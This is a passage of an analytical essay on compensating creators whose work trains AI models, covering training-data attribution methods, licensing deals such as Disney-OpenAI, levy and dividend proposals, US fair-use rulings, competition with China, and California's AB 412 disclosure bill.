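An exact calculation needs the value of every subset. Two articles have four subsets, but a hundred have about $10^{30}$, and each subset requires training another model. The method is much more practical for products that search the web before answering, because they use only a handful of documents each time. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) introduced a shortcut for this case that used as little as a ninth of the resources needed by earlier methods of equal accuracy. A news site could get paid this way when a chatbot consults its article, but the shortcut wouldn't cover a novelist whose book was in the training data.

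Splitting the credit also creates an opportunity for cheats. If someone posts nine reworded copies of a reporter's article and the model trains on all ten, the copies collect 90% of the credit. Under Gordon-Levitt's ranking, worthless text, the "drivel" that Schneier feared, would rank low because it contributes nothing to an output, but the ranking doesn't protect against mass-produced versions of something valuable, which AI can now write very cheaply. The best defence is probably to keep dated records of who published first and to leave developers free not to buy from suspicious sellers.

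Those records raise a privacy problem. Schneier on Security objects that working out who contributed to which words would be "both challenging and invasive". Somebody would have to connect old forum posts, including pseudonymous ones, to real names and bank accounts. Opt-in consent helps, since anyone who wants to stay anonymous can decline. A mediator like the one Lanier and Weyl proposed could also keep the names and give the AI company only membership numbers.

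### What attribution methods measure

Gordon-Levitt has acknowledged since 2023 that the technology to rank inputs doesn't exist, but he told the Web Summit audience that it was "not really impossible", despite what the big AI companies claimed. Researchers have made progress on this technology, though mostly with models far smaller than commercial ones.

Most of them start from influence functions, which estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. For a training document $z$ and an output $z'$, the usual formula is

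$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

Here $L$ is the model's error on a passage, and the gradient $\nabla L$ measures how that error would change if each of the model's numbers changed slightly. When the gradients for $z$ and $z'$ point the same way, training on the document also made the output more likely. $H$ describes the curvature of the error over the whole training set, and dividing by it corrects for how readily the numbers move in each direction. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens. $H$ is also far too big to calculate for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

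Text matching is simpler. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's own open models for passages that appear word for word in an answer. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds, but a match doesn't show that a document influenced the answer, because the model might have produced the same sentence without being trained on that document. And if payment depended on matches, an author whose work taught a model something about comic timing would get nothing unless the model repeated the author's words.

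Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the right documents. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, retrained them without the sentences that supported particular facts, and kept the facts that only the model trained on all the data had learned. They looked at the ten training sentences that each method scored as most influential. At best, 35% of these mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the models trained on Wikipedia, two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one half, and some were little more than datelines, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods did much better on one point of grammar, at up to 86%. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unfair compensation".

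Not all of these are errors, though. A model may learn that Paris is in France partly from thousands of sentences that only mention Paris. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also notes that the most influential passages don't always state the fact in question, and that this mismatch shrinks as models grow. So before anyone can rank inputs, somebody has to decide whether to pay the writer who explained a fact or the writers whose sentences influenced the model. Gordon-Levitt talks about rewarding good ideas and hard work, which suggests paying the writer who explained it, but influence functions measure how much each passage affected the model.

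Attribution is harder when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so they knew exactly which documents each fact came from. TRAK, a leading attribution method, found the source about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in one document, but found less than 10% of the sources when each fact appeared in fifty. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A simple word-matching method from search engines did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

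Yu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the error measure. If the model gives the correct word a probability $p$, the usual measure multiplies that word's gradient by $1-p$. At 99% confidence only a hundredth of the gradient remains, which makes it harder to identify the documents the model learned from. With a measure that lacks this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, the method found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents. Such a large gain from two simple changes suggests that attribution can still improve considerably.

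The best recent result for a model's main training, rather than later fine-tuning, is weaker. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) worked with models of up to 1.38 billion parameters and 18.2 billion tokens. Their method learns small corrections that make a model behave as if it had trained on particular subsets of the data, then works out which individual examples would explain the results. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing the training data, where 1 is perfect. On the largest model, STRIDE scored 0.167 and took 9.9 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, while LoGRA, an influence-function method, scored 0.114 and took about 52 hours.

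A correlation of 0.167 is better than nothing, but few people would accept being paid on that basis. Commercial models also train on hundreds of times as much text. Checking the estimates takes a lot of computing too. Retraining models to validate the attributions in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) took about 5,700 GPU-hours, and an auditor would have to do something similar.

The cost of tracing is an easier problem to solve than its accuracy. If half of a 5-cent output goes to contributors, tracing it has to cost much less than 2.5 cents, which rules out anything elaborate. But a company could trace a random sample of outputs and divide the whole pool in the same proportions, much as music societies have long used samples of what radio stations play. This wouldn't literally be Gordon-Levitt's "payment per output", but it would achieve nearly everything he wants from it. Sampling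 wouldn't make the tracing more accurate, however, because a biased method is just as biased on a sample.

### Buyouts and the Disney deal

Gordon-Levitt objects to buyouts for reasons that don't depend on this technology. At Web Summit he told the editor of *Newsweek* that the licences some news organisations had signed with AI companies were, as far as he understood them, often "one and done buyouts" that also "forgive the years of past theft". A publisher that takes a single fee has to agree a price before anyone knows what the product will earn, and it gives up its bargaining power just as the product becomes valuable. He called such deals short-sighted and thought the government would probably have to get involved.

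Two days after he published the sketch, Disney announced an agreement with OpenAI. Users of the video generator Sora could make short films with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters under the agreement, which would last three years. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. The agreement excluded performers' faces and voices, and the announcement mentioned no payment to the people who had drawn or written the characters.

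At the CES technology show in January 2026, Gordon-Levitt said he appreciated Disney's wish to protect creators and would see "how much that wish comes true". According to the website Rude Vulture, he guessed that any such deal probably released the AI company from claims over past use, and hoped that this one didn't. Huamani (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, quoted him as saying that creators would "get recourse for all the stuff that was stolen" once society accepts that they should be paid. He dislikes one-off settlements, such as the one between Anthropic and a group of authors, for the same reason.

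The deal lasted about three months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided in March 2026 to discontinue Sora and wind down the partnership, in which Disney was to receive stock warrants and no cash licensing fee. Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI's Sora Shutdown* adds that the companies never finalised the agreement and that no money changed hands. This is an awkward case for Gordon-Levitt, because a share of Sora's revenue would have stopped when Sora did, whereas Disney could have kept a fee paid on signing. An illustrator with rent to pay might sensibly prefer the fee, being less able than a large company to absorb such a loss.

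Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, worked out when she should. They modelled a music company that can pay each creator a fixed fee, a royalty based on estimated contribution, or a mixture. If the company cares only about profit, it should pay a fixed fee, since creators dislike unpredictable income and would want compensation for the risk. Royalties make sense only if somebody also cares that payment follows contribution, as Gordon-Levitt does. In that case the best royalty rate is

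$$\rho = \frac{\mathcal{I}}{\alpha},$$

kept between 0 and 1. $\alpha$ is the creator's aversion to risk, and $\mathcal{I}$ is how much her true contribution rises, on average, when the estimate rises by one unit. With $\alpha = 1$ and an estimate that overstates every change tenfold, $\mathcal{I}$ is 0.1 and so is the royalty rate.

They then measured $\mathcal{I}$ by removing one catalogue at a time from a music generator's training data and comparing the real effect with the estimates. Fixed fees were best for nearly all of the 22 creators. For six of them, one method's estimates tended to move in the wrong direction. In a second experiment, with 100 catalogues of written melodies and harmonies, the estimates were also not accurate enough for royalties. Zhang and colleagues also found that two methods could rank creators in a similar order but differ by orders of magnitude in the scores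 that set their pay. A ranking of inputs, which is all Gordon-Levitt asks for, would therefore not be enough to divide a pool.

This is a strong argument against attribution-based royalties at present, but it doesn't justify the permanent buyout. A creator could take a fixed fee for a year or two, keep her claims over past use and negotiate again when the product is earning more. Or a guild could take an agreed percentage of revenue and divide it under its own rules. Gordon-Levitt treats continuing payment and per-output attribution as one proposal, but he could separate them and lose little.

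### Paying without tracing

The AI dividend that Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed in 2023 requires no attribution. Companies would pay $0.001 into the fund for every generated word, with similar fees for images, and the US government would divide the money equally among all residents. They expected each person to receive a couple of hundred dollars a year. At $200 each for about 330 million people, the fund would need $66 billion a year, equal to the fees on 66 trillion generated words.

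One reader calculated that this seemingly small fee would have raised the price of a popular OpenAI model of the time to about 350 times its actual level. Charging a percentage of revenue instead would avoid this problem and spare companies from paying on outputs that earn them nothing. The dividend is otherwise easy to run because nobody has to identify contributors. But companies that paid in would receive a compulsory licence to train on public data, so people would lose the right to refuse, which Gordon-Levitt puts first.

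Collective licensing lies between the dividend and his sketch. In *Consent and Compensation*, Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose a levy on AI companies, starting with the largest, to pay copyright owners whose work the companies use without a licence. Owners who object could opt out and have their works removed, but they would first have to document an infringement, which makes the opt-out fairly demanding. The levy would also pay whoever holds the copyright, and Pasquale and Sun acknowledge that many creative workers have already transferred theirs.

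A licensing body would still need a rule for dividing the levy. Paying by volume of data is easy but ignores differences in value, as *AME* (2026) points out, and it would reward the mass production that worried Schneier and Raghavan. Equal payments to all members would do little for the distinctive artist whom Gordon-Levitt most wants to encourage. The body could instead pay each member according to their catalogue, using sales or readership as a rough guide to value and adding attribution scores as they become reliable. HitRecord similarly relied on people's judgment when its staff proposed a split and the members argued about it. A guild of 10,000 screenwriters could divide a negotiated sum in much the same way, without waiting for a method of tracing lines of dialogue to their sources.

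## Fair use, competition with China and disclosure laws

A guild can negotiate a percentage of an AI company's revenue only if the company needs something from the guild's members. In the United States, whether a developer needs permission from copyright owners depends mainly on fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission or payment. The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh but gives no formula for doing so.

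### The companies' case

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, which roughly means that it serves a new purpose. People buy a novel to read it, whereas a developer copies it to train a model. The companies argue that the model mostly retains patterns of language. Copyright protects an author's particular expression, but not patterns, ideas, facts or style. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that OpenAI and Microsoft therefore argue in court that their models "learn" from works rather than reproducing them. Whatever its moral merit, the comparison with learning has some legal force, because nobody needs a licence to learn from a book.

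The second factor is the nature of the work. Novels and songs get stronger protection than factual writing, which helps authors but rarely decides a case. The third is how much the user copied. Developers copy whole works, but courts have accepted this when the purpose required it. In 2015 a federal appeals court let Google scan millions of entire books without paying, because the public could only search them and see snippets.

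The last factor is the effect on the market for the original. A chatbot that writes a detective story doesn't replace any particular detective novel unless it reproduces one. It does compete with detective novelists, but so does every new detective novelist, and copyright exists partly to encourage new work. Masnick (2026), in a Techdirt post on fair use, adds that a ruling against training would endanger search engines, book scanning and text mining for research, which all depend on copying works in bulk. A judge could accept these arguments without thinking that a model resembles a person.

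### Gordon-Levitt's objection

In his March 2025 essay for HITRECORD, Gordon-Levitt called the practice theft and the fair-use defence "pretty questionable", while noting that he is not a copyright lawyer. He didn't go through the factors. He relied on the companies' behaviour instead: while their lawyers argued fair use in court, their policy teams were asking the White House for rules that would guarantee the right to train. He inferred that they weren't confident of winning. (His conversation with Yglesias for Slow Boring was about an op-ed on the same subject that he had written for *The Hollywood Reporter*.)

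The inference is weak. Damages for wilful infringement can reach $150,000 per work, so a developer that copied 500,000 books could in theory owe $75 billion. Even if its lawyers put the chance of that at only 5%, the expected loss would be $3.75 billion, which is reason enough to lobby. Gordon-Levitt also asked lawmakers in 2023 to amend intellectual-property law so that contributors would get paid, which by his own reasoning would mean he doubts that existing law entitles them to payment.

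Copyright covers only part of what Gordon-Levitt thinks people should own. At Web Summit, he listed "your ideas and your data, your content, your voice". Copyright protects much of the content, but it doesn't protect ideas, or data such as a phone's location history, which has no author. Lexington Institute's *How Hollywood Threatens U.S. AI Supremacy* criticizes his position, calling payment for all personal data "not only unworkable but unfair" and comparing it to suing a yearbook company for putting a school photograph online. That is a little unfair to him, since he mainly wants a share of what AI companies earn. But his December sketch assumes a right to payment, and copyright could supply only part of it. Even if authors won every pending case, a professor would have no copyright claim against a bot that explained her ideas in different words.

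Gordon-Levitt's best legal point comes from his argument about jobs. He wrote in the essay that if a company can copy everyone's work for nothing and produce "quasi-new content" for almost nothing, there is no longer a business case for paying creators. Lawyers call this market dilution, and judges disagree about whether it counts under the fourth fair use factor.

### What the courts have decided

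Gordon-Levitt also wrote in March 2025 that none of the lawsuits had been decided, but Judge Stephanos Bibas had ruled in one the month before, although it didn't concern generative AI. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search engine and trained it on about 25,000 memos, which a contractor wrote using thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' rival service. Headnotes are editors' short statements of the points of law in a judgment. Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them and that this was not fair use.

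On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court upheld his ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* described the decision as the first American appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, treated the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. She also noted that Ross's product created no new expression and only returned passages from existing judgments.

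Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the decision as a warning to companies like OpenAI. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, criticises the court's handling of merger, the rule that nobody can own a wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The ruling probably helps newspapers more than novelists, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news does much the same job as a newspaper, as Ross did much the same job as Westlaw, while one that drafts emails doesn't replace a novel. The ruling doesn't bind the courts in New York and California, where the largest generative AI cases are.

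In June 2025, two California judges found that training generative AI on books was fair use. *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a disclosure bill, quotes Judge William Alsup, who called the training "quintessentially transformative" in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He ruled separately on how Anthropic got the books. It had bought millions of print copies, cut them up and scanned them, which he allowed. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites, and he found this piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing", whatever Anthropic did with the books later. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had "preferred to steal them", which supports Gordon-Levitt's use of the word "steal" for the downloads but not for the training.

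In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over books that Meta had also taken from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but only because the authors had brought no meaningful evidence of market dilution. He wrote that with better evidence "it seems like the plaintiffs will often win", and found it hard to imagine that fair use would cover a tool that makes billions while flooding the market for the books it copied. Alsup had dismissed this worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like giving one person the means to generate countless books with little effort. Gordon-Levitt would agree with Chhabria. The judges' disagreement is about scale, which is also the best reason for treating a professor-bot differently from a tutor.

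In a report that May, the US Copyright Office had concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026). The Office also took dilution seriously, but its opinion doesn't bind judges.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. AP (2026) put the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and reported that authors or publishers had claimed 91% of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported that the judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small. The payment per book is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750 and a fiftieth of the maximum. The authors' lawyers had asked for $320 million in fees, which would leave about $2,450 per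 book.

Anthropic paid the settlement because it had pirated the books, not because it had trained on them. Under Alsup's ruling, it could have bought a second-hand copy of each book, scanned it and trained on it without owing the author anything. The settlement therefore gives companies a strong reason to buy the books they train on but hardly any reason to share revenue with authors.

The most important case still pending in mid-November 2026 combined about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. In September, the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, counts 10.8 million works at stake. If each counted separately, the minimum damages would be $8.1 billion. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56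 briefs from outsiders. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds supported the plaintiffs, while the Authors Alliance and the American Library Association supported OpenAI.

The US Justice Department also supported OpenAI. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) summarises the department's argument that dilution is a "deeply flawed" theory, because a work that merely belongs to the same genre as the plaintiff's doesn't infringe. The department wants judges to assess training separately from the model's later outputs, a distinction that the law professor Sag (2026) also highlights in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. Separating them would make it very hard for authors to win on the fourth factor, since nearly all the harm they fear comes from outputs.

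Authors can also point to lost licence fees as evidence of harm. Chhabria rejected this argument as circular, because nobody owes a fee if training is fair use. But in 1994 the appeals court that reviews Stein's rulings ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. It counted the lost fees because publishers already had a practical way to license copies. Copyright Alliance (2026) cites that decision and argues that robust markets for AI training licences now exist. The talent agency CAA filed a brief, joined by Cate Blanchett, arguing that such licences are workable. So the claim that payment schemes can't work also matters legally, because each licensing body that succeeds weakens the companies' defence, at least in New York.

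Anthropic is also defending a suit by music publishers over song lyrics. It argues that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyrics to appear in outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 Judge Eumi Lee appeared open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). On 4 November a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over a further 20,000 songs but allowed them to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

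### The race with China

OpenAI's and Google's proposals for the AI action plan the White House was preparing annoyed Gordon-Levitt in March 2025. Fox News' *Trump urged by Ben Stiller, Paul McCartney and hundreds of stars* quotes OpenAI's claim that the government could "avoid forfeiting our AI lead to the PRC" by preserving American models' ability to learn from copyrighted material. The reasoning is that Chinese developers will train on everything they can find, so American companies will fall behind if they have to ask and pay, and so will the American military. More than 400 actors, musicians and film-makers replied in an open letter that leadership in AI need not come at the expense of the creative industries, and that the companies could negotiate licences.

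The Justice Department adopted the companies' argument in September 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* that the department treated training as a national-security matter. Albanese (2026) quotes the department's warning in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that paid licensing would put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage". The department added that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences. This is a good objection to up-front fees. A share of revenue would be much easier on a small company, because a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing, although it would still need everyone's consent.

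Gordon-Levitt concedes the companies aren't "entirely wrong" about China, and says he wants democracies to have the best AI for their defence. So, as a test, he proposes letting the companies use everyone's data free for national security but making them share the money when they sell to any other industry. He is sure they would refuse, because they exist to make money.

They probably would refuse, but the policy might still be unsafe. The same model may be used to write marketing copy and to analyse intelligence, and sales to ordinary customers help pay for training it. A levy on those sales leaves less money for the next model, which the military would also have used. The effect depends on the rate, since 2% of revenue would be hard to notice but half could hurt a great deal. The test is at least practical, because a company can separate its defence contracts from its other income even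 though it can't separate the models. Chhabria made a similar distinction in *Kadrey*, where he suggested that training for non-profit purposes such as national security might be fair use despite some dilution.

At Web Summit, Gordon-Levitt described a meeting at which a Silicon Valley "heavy hitter" told Hollywood figures there was no time to work out compensation, because America would lose to China. He thinks this story is borrowed from the Manhattan Project, in which whoever built the bomb first would win the war. He argued that AI is different because models improve "bit by bit" and there will be no "Hiroshima moment".

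AI progress in 2026 makes this less comforting than it was in November 2025. Within a year, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and were doing a growing share of the leading companies' own research. New models still came out one at a time, so he may be right that there is no button to press. But if AI speeds up the research behind the next AI, a lead of a few months can widen, and a country could gain a decisive advantage through a series of ordinary releases.

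Gordon-Levitt's case for payment doesn't depend on gradual progress, though, because a company can train now and pay later from the model's revenue. An opt-in consent rule would delay training and leave developers with less data. The race with China is therefore a much stronger argument against opt-in consent than against payment, but he tends to defend the two together.

Stephen Messer of Collective[i] challenged Gordon-Levitt on China at the Fortune conference in December 2025. Messer claimed, Fortune reported, that privacy rules had decimated the American facial-recognition industry and let China take a dominant lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt replied that opponents of regulation "often cherry-pick" bad laws, and that the United States needed "a good middle ground".

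He was right about the cherry-picking, and Messer's example is a poor comparison for paying people whose work trains AI. Privacy rules can stop a company from collecting faces at all. They also may not explain much of the gap, because China's government was an enormous customer for the technology. Still, Gordon-Levitt didn't say where the middle ground lies, and a scheme with opt-in consent, individual prices and half of revenue would be far from the middle.

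A government could also apply the same rule to everyone who sells in its market. Constantin contrasts the Justice Department's position with Recital 106 of the European Union's AI Act, which is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. An American levy could likewise cover Chinese companies' sales to Americans, but not their sales in other countries or a free model that anyone can download.

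### California's AB 412

Gordon-Levitt also supported a more modest measure, AB 412, a California bill from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In HITRECORD's video *AI companies are robbing everyone*, he said the bill would force companies to be transparent about the content and data they had taken.

The version before the Senate in June 2026 was narrower than that. It would have required developers to put a request form on their websites, but not to publish anything about their data. Copyright owners could use the form to prove their identity and give the registration numbers of their works. The developer would then have had 30 days to search its training data, including for cropped or reformatted copies, and send the owner a list of the works it found. Unregistered works, which include nearly all forum posts and family photographs, didn't qualify. The bill exempted models trained only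 on licensed works or freely available datasets, and university models for non-commercial research.

Each day past the deadline counted as a separate violation, for which the developer owed $1,000 or the owner's actual losses, whichever was greater. A developer that answered one illustrator 20 days late could owe her $20,000, and a thousand such delays would cost $20 million. Bauer-Kahan agreed to give developers 30 days to correct a violation before anyone could sue. The software industry's trade group, BSA (2026), still complained of "massive statutory liability" for failing to meet demands that are "often impossible to satisfy". A coalition of opponents added that the costs would fall hardest on start-ups.

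The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that usually defends fair use, also opposed the bill. Its letter (Alajaji, 2026) cited the many pending lawsuits as evidence that copyright holders are "neither powerless nor unprotected". That is true of *The New York Times*, but according to the committee's analysis, supporters answer that an artist has to file a lawsuit to find out whether a company used a particular picture, and most artists can't afford one. Opponents also argued that the information would be useless because training is fair use. The analysis replies that fair use depends on the facts of each case, including how the developer got the work.

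After *Bartz*, the most valuable thing an author can learn is whether the developer bought her book or pirated it. AB 412 wouldn't have told her, because it required only a list of the works used. The bill would have helped more with licensing, since a guild could negotiate knowing which of its members' works were used to train a model. In *Center for Journalism and Liberty at Open Markets Applauds California Assembly’s Passing*, the Open Markets Institute, which supported the bill, called it a preliminary step and said that "transparency alone is not enough".

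The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026, by 6 to 2 and 12 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, which decides whether bills with significant costs advance. The committee held it back on 13 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 412*, and the bill died when the legislative session ended. A new version would have to start the process again in 2027.
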